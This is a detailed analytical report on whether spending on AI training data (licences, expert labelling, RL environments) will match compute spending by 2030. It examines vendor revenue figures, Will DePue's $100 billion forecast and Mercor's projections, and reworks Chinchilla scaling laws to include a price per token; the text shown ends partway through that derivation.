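# Forecasts of spending on AI training data and whether it will match spending on compute

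## What data spending and compute spending include

Besides staff, companies that build large AI models need computing power (compute) and training data. They mostly rent compute as time on specialised chips. Training data is the text, worked examples and graded exercises from which a model learns. For years, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), spent heavily on chips but took most of their data from the public internet for almost nothing. They now also pay publishers, lawyers, doctors, programmers and builders of simulated workplaces. Some forecasters expect spending on data to rival spending on compute by 2030, and one forecast puts data spending at $100 billion a year.

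Data spending and compute spending are both hard to define. The same data budget can be twice compute spending or less than a hundredth of it, depending on which compute a forecaster counts.

### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right answers more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Some developers then add a middle stage of further training on selected code, mathematics and academic writing. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares this stage to close reading of textbooks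 after a pass through the whole library.

Post-training follows, using a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. In part of it, the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to its scores. An RL task is a problem and a way to grade attempts at it. An RL environment is the simulated setting where the model attempts the task, such as a copy of a business application.

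Reinforcement learning (RL) needs surprisingly little human writing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cites an estimate for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in its September 2025 report *AI in 2030*. By that estimate, R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens attempting to solve them. The problems are a data cost, and the attempts are a compute cost.

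RL needs a reliable grader. A computer can grade code by running it to check whether it works. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down in detail what a good one looks like, as ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on these professionals, points out.

### Why pretraining text was nearly free, and how much of it there is

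Data spending here means money that developers actually paid for data. For web text it was close to zero, because people had already written the text for other reasons and automated programs could copy it cheaply. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) write that developers gathered most training data "for virtually no cost", and they know of no payment to the people who wrote web text. They also estimate that hiring people at very low wages to write the same amount of text from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. That estimate is a replacement cost, so it does not count as data spending here.

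The supply of text is finite, though. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and assumed some 250 billion pages, about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Multiplying these figures out gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, and their simulation, which varies each input over its plausible range, gives a median of 510 trillion. They then made two corrections that largely cancel out. Filtering experiments suggested that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on after duplicates are removed. But training on the same text more than once can also improve a model, and they treat this as multiplying the stock three to five times.

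The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The full projection averages this trend with one derived from growth in compute and gives a similar result, with a median exhaustion date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers who "overtrain", meaning they train smaller models on extra data to make them cheaper to run, would run out sooner. Modest overtraining moves the date to 2027, and extreme overtraining moves it to 2025.

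These dates have changed before. In 2022 Epoch AI projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Its 2024 revision gave a later date because well-filtered web text had turned out to work better than hand-picked collections, and repeating data did less harm than expected. In 2025, *AI in 2030* kept the estimated stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, raised the estimated growth of datasets to 2.7-fold a year, and still projected that frontier training runs could use the whole stock before 2030. It also argued that images, video and synthetic data (training data that a model produces) could allow training to keep growing after that. By November 2026 Huxiu was describing the good public text as essentially used up, though this is an industry impression rather than a measurement.

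Villalobos and colleagues estimated in a footnote that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Developers therefore buy small amounts of data that the web lacks, rather than general text in bulk from writers. In another note, the same group observed that top laboratories' spending on compute "dwarfs" their spending on data, but added that they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Later forecasts, in effect, try to estimate when that reversal would happen and how much money would be spent.

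### What developers pay for, and who can see it

The most familiar data purchase is a licence, which gives a developer the right to train on text or images that a publisher or platform controls. Kandpal and Raffel list agreements with The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock.

AI developers usually get expert labour through a data vendor, a company that sells them data, specialists' time or RL environments. ifeng followed a writer who found work through one vendor, Mercor, on a project with several hundred people. They wrote questions a user might ask and ideal answers to them, then listed the criteria that made each answer ideal, and a single item took hours. Rates vary widely. The advertisement that attracted the writer offered at least $45 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering a civil rights attorney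 $400 an hour.

Vendors also sell RL environments. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes vendors moving from labelling pictures and text to building tasks, sandboxed software and programs that check results. It also describes a less visible market in records of real work. One founder asked a contact at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the contact suggested selling the large amount of user activity data that the founder's application had collected. Quoted prices ran from 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and up to around 10,000 yuan for a complete piece of work.

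Finally, data spending includes the pay of developers' own staff who commission, write, clean and check data, though it looks like any other payroll expense.

Little of this spending is public. The parties to a licence often announce it, but usually not the price. Most vendors are private companies, and only scattered figures about their revenue become public. For example, The Information reported in July 2026, from a financial document, that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Totals also combine different kinds of spending. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year that six Chinese laboratories spend with American data-labelling firms, and notes that no source separates out RL environments. Almost nothing is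 public about private sales of company records or the cost of in-house teams.

Developers' accounts give only an upper limit on data spending. Epoch AI divided Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for developing models (all of which it treated as compute), $2.7 billion for running them, and $2.9 billion for everything else, including salaries, offices, marketing and data. If that breakdown is right, Anthropic's data spending was below 71% of its development compute spending, and presumably far below. The figures come from press reports of company projections, and the limit would be higher if Anthropic counts some purchased data as a training cost. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published accounts when they listed their shares, and Epoch AI could separate out their staff costs as well. Data and all other remaining business expenses came to 61% of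 development compute spending at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai.

Data spending and compute spending overlap. According to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running trained models) as on salaries, so some of the money a developer pays Mercor for data goes to compute. A developer that generates synthetic data on its own chips records the cost as compute. This report leaves that cost out of data spending unless otherwise stated.

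### Four measures of compute

The narrowest measure of compute spending is the cost of the final training run, which produces a released model. R&D compute also includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that are never released. Adding inference gives a developer's total compute bill. The widest measure is capital expenditure, which covers building data centres and filling them with chips.

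Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. The $5 billion is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research cost had been spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two, which makes $2 billion incurred in 2024. It estimated the cost of the final runs model by model. GPT-4.5, the most expensive, probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $400 million, most of the $500 million for final runs. None of these figures are audited, and the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as estimated, they would still be a small part of R&D compute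 spending.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the OpenAI analysis for two Chinese developers, because one company in one year might not be representative. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends a good deal on an uncertain estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12% without them. The sample is small, but the three companies differ in size by a factor of more than twenty, and all of them spent most of their R&D compute budget on something other than the final run.

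Capital expenditure raises a different problem, because the companies that build the data centres are mostly not the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The spending also buys several years of use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' AI capital expenditure at nearly $700 billion for 2026 and notes that part of it pays for future capacity. Comparing one year's data purchases with one year's construction therefore sets what a developer uses up against assets that another company will own for years.

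Suppose, for illustration, that a developer the size of OpenAI in 2024 had spent $1 billion on data. The compute figures are the estimates above, except for the one in the last row, which is Axios' 2026 figure projected back using the 70% annual growth that Epoch AI reports for the cloud companies.

| Compute measure, 2024 | Compute spending | Data-to-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs | $0.5 billion | 2 |
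| OpenAI's R&D compute | $5 billion | 0.2 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute plus inference | $6.8 billion | 0.15 |
| Large cloud companies' capital expenditure | about $240 billion | 0.004 |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it sets one company's data spending against a whole industry's construction spending; it should use an industry-wide data total. But even among the first three rows, which all describe the same company, the ratio changes by a factor of more than thirteen. The table is therefore consistent with both the claim that data already costs more than training and the claim that data is a minor expense.

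### What "matching" can mean

The simplest version of the claim that data spending will match compute spending is that the two will be equal in dollars, for a specified measure of compute spending and in a specified year. The hypothetical developer's data spending passed its compute spending on final training runs long ago, but is still only a fifth of its spending on R&D compute.

The claim that data spending will grow as fast as compute spending is much weaker than the claim that it will reach the same level, though the two are easy to confuse on a chart of two steep lines. If data spending grows by a factor *g* each year and compute spending by a factor *c*, the ratio of data to compute spending after *t* years is the starting ratio times (*g*/*c*)^*t*, so equal growth leaves it unchanged. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year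 and Anthropic's at fourfold. If the ratio starts at 0.2 and compute spending triples each year, data spending would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to catch up in four years. If compute spending only doubled each year, threefold growth in data spending would be enough, so a forecast of parity always depends partly on a forecast of compute spending. It also depends on which compute spending is counted. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of final training runs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Data spending that tripled every year would gain on costs growing at that rate but only keep pace with OpenAI's total compute spending.

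If data and compute are equally important, a shortage of good data would slow a developer as much as a shortage of chips. This does not imply that developers will spend equal amounts on them. Every large language model of the past decade needed web text, for example, and developers paid almost nothing for it.

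## Vendor revenue and its extrapolation to 2030

In the blog post *A Stargate for Data* (2026), Will DePue, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, estimates that vendors together receive about $7 billion a year and expects data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. He writes that developers should end up investing "equally in data as compute". The title refers to Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, because DePue wants an effort on that scale for data.

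### DePue's argument

DePue starts from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably when developers enlarge the model and its training data together. Each further improvement takes much more of both. Compute has kept pace so far, but free text has not, and DePue cites the same stock of about 300 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. RL helped somewhat, because the web also held many mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but he thinks the hard ones are running out too.

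More efficient training could in principle remove the shortage. A person can learn a subject from one textbook, while a model might need the equivalent of hundreds. DePue does not rule out a method that closes this gap, but he thinks progress is too slow and unpredictable to plan around. He adds that no method can teach a model information that nobody recorded, such as how an office actually handles an unusual case. Huxiu reports that Mercor estimates only 2% to 5% of the data that frontier developers need is finished, which would make the full requirement 20 to 50 times what they have now. Mercor sells training data, so it has an interest in a low percentage.

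The rest of the useful data is in private archives, company systems and people's heads. Developers have to pay to license it or to create it, as Anthropic did by scanning books.

So far this supports only the conclusion that developers will pay for more data than they used to. To estimate how much they will spend, DePue relies on two further claims. He says that data and compute have "equivalent importance", so their budgets should be comparable, although equal importance does not imply comparable budgets. He also says that vendor revenue is already growing in line with his forecast.

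DePue also expects data to stay valuable as the gaps in a model's knowledge get smaller. Citing "O-ring logic", he expects the last data about a field such as accounting to be worth more than the first. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and economists use it for production in which one faulty part ruins the whole product. If a model can do 99 of the 100 tasks in a job, the employer still has to keep someone for the last one. Data about that task might raise the model's average score by only 1%, but it would let the employer automate the whole job, so it could be worth a good part of the combined salaries of everyone who does that job.

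This reasoning gives the most a developer would pay. The actual price also depends on what the data costs to produce and how many sellers compete. A hospital with a unique set of records may face less competition than an accountant describing an awkward tax case that thousands of others could describe. DePue's evidence is that the market has moved from unskilled labelling to obscure expert work while revenues have kept rising. That trend fits his theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers have had more money to spend.

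A commenter on the post argues that the scarcer this data becomes, the more its owners gain by keeping it, and expects most large companies to forbid AI developers from retaining any of theirs. Scarcity would then raise the price of each dataset but reduce the number for sale, so total spending could rise or fall.

DePue also calls the data industry "an excellent AGI long, ASI short", meaning that investors in it would profit from AGI and lose from ASI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI far beyond human ability. On this view, vendors should prosper while AI spreads through the economy job by job, because each job needs its own data, and suffer if superintelligence makes human data unnecessary. DePue adds that by then "it's probably over for everything else too", so investors would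 have lost out whatever they had bought.

Investment advice can ignore the scenario in which no investment matters, but a spending forecast has to include it. If there is a 30% chance that models stop needing purchased data before 2030, there is at least a 30% chance that data spending in 2030 falls short of $100 billion. *Feeding the machine* (2025), a feature in The Verge by Dzieza and Field, includes some evidence on whether the need for purchased data is falling. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told them that if the developers are right about where AI is heading, their need for human data should fall as performance rises, but they were spending more on it than ever.

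### Tenfold growth gives $70 billion

DePue's forecasts in the post differ in size. In one sentence he predicts that developers will invest equally in data and compute, and also that they will spend "a significant fraction of their compute budgets on data". In the next he predicts trillions of dollars for compute and hundreds of billions for data, about a tenth as much. He then says it is reasonable to expect vendor spending to grow more than tenfold by 2030. Tenfold growth from $7 billion would bring it to $70 billion, and reaching $100 billion would take 14.3-fold growth.

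To grow from *B* to *T* in *n* years, spending must increase each year by a factor of (*T*/*B*)^(1/*n*). The table applies this formula to each version, starting from $7 billion in 2026. The last row assumes compute spending of $1 trillion a year, which is a low reading of "trillions".

| Version of the forecast | Data spending in 2030 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | $70 billion | 1.8-fold |
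| More than $100 billion | $100 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Hundreds of billions | $200 billion or more | 2.3-fold or more |
| Equal to compute | $1 trillion | 3.5-fold |

These rates assume four full years of growth. If the $7 billion figure is for mid-2026 and spending has to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by the start of 2030, only three and a half years remain, and the required growth is 2.1-fold a year.

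Data spending could reach the forecast $100 billion without gaining on compute spending, so evidence for that forecast does little to support the forecast of parity. Suppose data spending grows 1.94-fold a year, the exact rate behind the table's second row, while a developer's compute spending triples every year, as OpenAI's has. After four years, the ratio of data spending to compute spending would be less than a fifth of its starting value. The ratio of data spending to the capital expenditure of the large cloud companies, which has grown by 70% a year, would rise 1.7-fold over the same period.

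### Mercor's revenue and growth

DePue does not break down his $7 billion, so the only way to test it is to add up what is known about individual vendors. Mercor is the best documented. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, published by The Information in July 2026, draws on the company's financial documents and reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

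"Gross" revenue includes the two thirds that Mercor pays its contractors. *Mercor*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, warns that this figure makes the business look better than it is. That matters to Mercor's shareholders, but the gross figure is the right measure of data spending because it is what customers paid.

The Information wrote that first-half revenue was "up 70% from all of last year". This compares six months with twelve, and it implies revenue of about $361 million for the whole of 2025 (614 divided by 1.7). In retelling the story, 茄子 turned the comparison into 70% growth year on year, while also saying that the half-year had beaten all of 2025. The year-on-year version cannot be right. It would mean that Mercor took in $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone, a rate of $722 million a year. Yet as Dzieza and Field report, Mercor announced only in September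 2025 that it had reached a run rate of $500 million. (A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

The true growth rate was much higher. Sacra puts Mercor's run rate at $34.6 million at the end of 2024 and $760 million at the end of 2025. If the run rate grew smoothly between those points, passing through $500 million in September, Mercor earned about $55 million in the first half of 2025 and about $320 million in the full year. The full-year figure is reasonably close to the $361 million that The Information's comparison implies. Even if the whole difference belongs in the first half, Mercor earned only about $100 million in those six months. Its first-half revenue therefore grew between sixfold and elevenfold in a year. The mistake matters for the forecast because growth of 70% a year is below the pace DePue needs, while sixfold growth is far above it.

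A company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue over the past year. 茄子 also reports, from the same documents, that Mercor's run rate reached $2 billion in June 2026. Doubling its first-half revenue gives only $1.2 billion, and its revenue over the twelve months to June was probably about $900 million. DePue cites a rumour that Mercor is "doing $2 billion in revenue", which is more than twice that. If his $7 billion adds up run rates like this one, it reflects the pace of spending at mid-year, not the total for a year.

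The several reports of the $2 billion figure all seem to trace back to Mercor. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, attributes it to the company and calls it "annual recurring revenue", a term from subscription software. Mercor's customers do not subscribe, and they can end a project at short notice. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, reports that in May 2026 Mercor said it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. If that was two thirds of revenue, the company was earning at least $21 million a week, or $1.1 billion a year. This is only a minimum, so it does not refute the $2 billion, but it fits the half-year average better. June may have been an unusually strong month. If so, revenue soon grew past that level, since Sacra estimates a run rate of $3 billion by the end of October.

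One vendor's growth is also a poor guide to the whole market's. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, then one of the two largest vendors, and hired its chief executive. Many rival developers took their business elsewhere because they did not want to buy from a company that Meta half owned. Demand at Handshake, a student recruitment company that had begun selling expert data that year, tripled overnight. Some of Mercor's new revenue in the following months must have been spending that developers had moved from Scale.

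### The other vendors

Huxiu puts the 2024 revenue of Surge AI, long Scale's main rival, at about $1.2 billion, citing a 2025 Forbes interview with Surge's founder, Edwin Chen. Dzieza and Field say only that it reportedly exceeded $1 billion. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe Surge's run rate was nearer $1 billion at the start of 2026. Together, these figures suggest that Surge hardly grew in 2025, when Mercor's run rate rose 22-fold. That is possible, but the $1 billion estimate for 2026 could equally be an old figure that is still being repeated.

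The figures for Scale's 2024 revenue conflict more clearly. Dzieza and Field give a reported $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel, citing Sacra, give more than $1.4 billion. Both could be right if Sacra's figure is a year-end run rate, as its figures for Mercor are, and Scale grew quickly during the year. Scale also gets much of its revenue from work unrelated to training data, including AI applications and government contracts. It told The Verge in 2025 that its data and applications businesses each brought in "nine figures", meaning between $100 million and $1 billion. The $2 billion it reportedly expected for 2025 is revenue for the whole company.

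| Vendor | Annual revenue | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | Run rate, June 2026 |
| Surge | $1 billion to $1.2 billion | Run rate, January 2026; revenue, 2024 |
| Scale (data business only) | $0.1 billion to $1 billion | Company statement, 2025 |
| Handshake (AI data business only) | $0.15 billion | Run rate, November 2025 |
| Micro1 | $0.1 billion | Run rate, July 2025 |

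The total is between $3.4 billion and $4.5 billion, so other sellers and growth since these dates would have to supply at least $2.5 billion more to reach DePue's $7 billion. There are many other sellers. Turing and Invisible both moved into training data from other businesses, and Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that build RL environments, though nearly all had fewer than 20 employees. Most of the figures in the table are also at least a year old, and the market is growing fast. The $7 billion is therefore plausible, but the public figures confirm only about half of it.

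Adding the $500 million a year that six Chinese developers reportedly spend with American vendors to those vendors' revenue would count it twice. The figure is also fourth-hand. EconoTimes attributes it to Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies.

Mercor's share of that money seems to be small. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) repeats a New York Post story, based on Forbes, that about 2% of Mercor's second-quarter revenue came from China. Mercor earned $614 million in the first half, so 2% of one quarter is less than $12 million. If the $500 million is right, nearly all of it goes to other vendors. Huxiu puts the core budget for high-end training data in China at between 1 billion and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is less than the $500 million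 that six Chinese companies supposedly spend with American vendors alone. Either the Forbes figure includes a good deal of ordinary labelling, or one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Other estimates of the total

Dzieza and Field report rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that developers spent over $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. DePue's later figure is lower, at $7 billion. The market is very unlikely to have shrunk that much while its best-documented vendor grew severalfold, so the two figures probably cover different things.

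The most likely difference is in-house work, which DePue explicitly excludes from his $7 billion. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a guide on a recruitment company's blog, cites a market-research estimate that outside providers do 69% of all data labelling. If frontier developers split their spending the same way, $7 billion paid to vendors implies about $10 billion in total. Tenfold growth would then give $100 billion, and two of DePue's forecasts would agree. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the 69% covers every kind of labelling, including pictures for driverless cars, and is a share of the work rather than of the spending.

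Lu also cites a 2025 investigation by Time, which found that each major developer spent roughly $1 billion a year on human-made data. Five such developers would spend $5 billion, half the figure the insiders gave The Verge for the same year. This twofold difference leaves a lot of uncertainty in a forecast's starting point and also affects its growth rate. From $10 billion in 2025, spending would have to grow only 1.6-fold a year to reach $100 billion in 2030.

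Market researchers expect much less. Lu quotes a projection from Grand View Research that the market for data collection and labelling will grow 28% a year, from $3.77 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about a sixth of DePue's $100 billion. The comparison is poor because the category includes labelling for many industries besides AI development and may leave out RL environments. The 2024 figure also looks low, because Surge and Scale alone reported revenue equal to more than half of it. Projections of this kind usually apply a moderate growth rate to data from a survey of existing companies, a method that would have missed Mercor.

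### What vendor revenue misses

Vendor revenue excludes the data work that developers do in-house, and several do a great deal of it. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human-data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and that xAI has hired tutors for its models directly since it was founded. One of Huxiu's sources says that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data in some form. At some Chinese companies, teams label data while they wait for access to chips. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, buys very little data from outside, so a forecaster who looked only at vendors would conclude that it spends almost nothing on data.

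When a developer moves work in-house, vendor revenue falls by more than data spending does. Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A developer that hired the same experts itself could save up to a third of the bill, minus whatever it spent on recruiting and supervising them. For every dollar Mercor loses in revenue, data spending might fall by only 20 or 30 cents, and the amount of data would stay the same. A drop in vendor revenue could therefore mean that developers are paying less for the same data.

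Vendor revenue also does not include data that developers get by buying whole companies. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their private code, which they can turn into RL environments. Humanlaya, a Chinese vendor, looks for bankrupt companies that once had about 100 employees, because their emails and chats record how a business of that size worked. A developer that buys such a company itself records the cost as an acquisition.

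### What vendor revenue overstates

Some vendor revenue comes from customers other than AI developers. These customers accounted for about 9% of Mercor's first-half revenue, or about $55 million, and they account for a much larger share of Scale's. Vendors also sell evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. A developer may use the results to decide what data to buy next, but the evaluations themselves are not training data.

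Adding up vendors' revenue can count the same money twice when one vendor subcontracts to another. In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to help produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Those customers' payments counted as revenue at Scale, and the part that Scale passed on counted again at Mercor. This added little to the total, because Mercor's gross revenue was only about $10 million at the time, according to The Information.

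Subcontracting chains appear to be longer in China. Huxiu describes a 5 million yuan order that passed through successive layers of subcontractors. The people at the bottom received between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item and padded 95% of the work. If three companies handled such an order in turn and each kept a fifth of what it received, they would report combined revenue of 12.2 million yuan for 5 million yuan of data spending. Huxiu also reports that some vendors have booked gambling turnover as revenue. Both practices are reasons to distrust totals for the Chinese market, but that market is too small to distort a global figure of $7 billion very much.

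Mercor told Huxiu that it makes some datasets for a single customer and sells others to several, which spreads the cost of the experts' time over more orders. Selling the same dataset to several developers does not inflate spending, since each buyer pays, but it makes spending a less reliable measure of how much data is produced. Spending could double without anyone producing more data, or grow more slowly than the supply of data if vendors pass the savings on.

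### Mercor's own forecast for 2030

Mercor's projection for 2030 is bolder than DePue's. 周 reports, from fundraising material that The Information obtained, that the company told potential investors to expect nearly $69 billion of revenue that year. It also expected its revenue run rate to rise from $2 billion in June 2026 to $2.8 billion by the end of the year, a pace of just under twofold a year. Sacra's October estimate suggests that Mercor has already exceeded that pace. If revenue rises steadily to the year-end target, it will total about $1.8 billion in 2026, and it would then have to grow about 2.5-fold in each of the next four years to reach $69 billion.

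Most of that money would not be data spending by AI developers. Mercor expects 57% of its 2030 revenue to come from the Fortune 2000, a list of large companies in all industries, and less than a third from foundation-model companies. According to 茄子, it expects AI startups and large companies together to provide more of its revenue than foundation-model companies by 2028. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), proposes testing AI agents on these customers' own work and helping them adapt openly available models to their needs. Part of that is training data, but companies outside the AI industry would pay for it, so a comparison of data and compute spending that included it would also have to include the compute those companies train on.

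At most a third of the $69 billion, or $23 billion, is therefore relevant to DePue's forecast. If foundation-model companies account for 91% of Mercor's revenue throughout 2026, they will pay it about $1.7 billion this year. $23 billion would be just under 14 times as much, which means growth of 1.9-fold a year, almost exactly what DePue needs from the market as a whole. Mercor therefore projected no faster growth than that in its sales to model makers, even in a document written to attract investors.

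A shortage of experts probably wouldn't prevent spending from reaching $100 billion. Sacra estimates that Mercor's experts earn a little over $85 an hour on average. At that rate, two thirds of $100 billion would pay for about 780 million hours of work, or roughly 390,000 people working full time for a year. More than 30,000 contractors already work for Mercor in a typical week, many of them part time, and the company says it has five million people in its network.

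Investors do not seem to have fully believed the projection. Mercor told them to expect its gross margin to rise from 27% in 2025 to 56% in 2030, which would mean a gross profit of almost $39 billion on that year's projected revenue of $69 billion. In November 2026 they valued the company at $20 billion, about half of that gross profit. Even after allowing for overheads and the high returns that investors in young companies demand, anyone who believed the forecast should have been willing to pay several times more.

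## Why equal importance need not mean equal spending

Starting from scaling laws, DePue infers equal budgets for data and compute from their equal importance. The equality in those laws is between growth in a model's parameters and growth in its tokens of training text, not between dollar amounts. Once tokens have a price, the best split of a budget depends on that price and on how well extra compute can make up for missing data.

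### What scaling laws measure

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs in order to predict larger ones. It usually predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses the next token, so lower is better. The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, which had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula:

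L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The term with *N* is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with *D* is the penalty for too little training text. Both penalties shrink slowly as *N* and *D* grow. If β is 0.37, doubling the data removes only 22% of the data penalty.

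Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, because at that point making the model slightly larger lowers the loss exactly as much as training on fewer tokens raises it.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the number of parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*) should grow in step, each roughly with the square root of compute. Under an influential 2020 law, a developer with ten times the compute should instead make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, which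 had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

The rule has held up better than the formula's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
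|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 0.339 | 411 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which distorted the predictions. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones give about 20, which agrees with the ratio used to train Chinchilla and with two other methods in the original paper. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis using a different method of reading the chart. It again found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, but with an uncertainty more than forty times as wide as Hoffmann and colleagues had reported.

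*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers who overtrain small models depart from the rule on purpose. They want more data than the rule calls for, but wanting more data does not determine how much they should pay for it.

### Equal growth in tokens, unequal growth in dollars

Suppose a developer follows the rule and doubles both the size of the model (*N*) and the amount of training text (*D*). Compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so it quadruples. If prices stay the same, the compute bill also quadruples while the data bill only doubles, so the ratio of data spending to compute spending halves. A hundredfold increase in compute spending would go with a tenfold increase in data spending, and the price of a token would have to rise tenfold to keep the ratio unchanged.

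The scaling law that DePue starts from implies that, at constant prices, data spending should fall further and further behind compute spending. If spending on a final training run tripled in a year, the developer would want about 1.7 times as many tokens. Cheaper compute would raise that number, since the same money would buy more operations. Scarcity could also push up the price of tokens, as DePue expects, but then the forecast of parity depends on how fast that price rises, which the scaling law does not predict.

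### Putting a price on each token

The usual rule treats text as free. Let *p* be the price of a token and *c* the price of one operation, and suppose the developer trains on each token once. Compute spending *K* is then 6*cND*, and data spending *S* is *pD*.

Making the model 1% larger adds 1% of *K* to the bill and lowers the loss by about 1% of αA·N^−α. Buying 1% more tokens adds 1% of *K* + *S*, because the developer has to pay for the tokens and also for training on them, and it lowers the loss by about 1% of βB·D^−β. If one of these gave a larger reduction per dollar, the developer should move money towards it. At the best split they are equal:

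αA·N^−α / K = βB·D^−β / (K + S)

Rearranging gives the data-to-compute ratio:

S/K = (βB·D^−β)/(αA·N^−α) − 1

When data is free, *S* is zero and this reduces to the Chinchilla rule. *S* equals *K* only if the developer buys so few tokens that the weighted data penalty, βB·D^−β, is twice the weighted size penalty.

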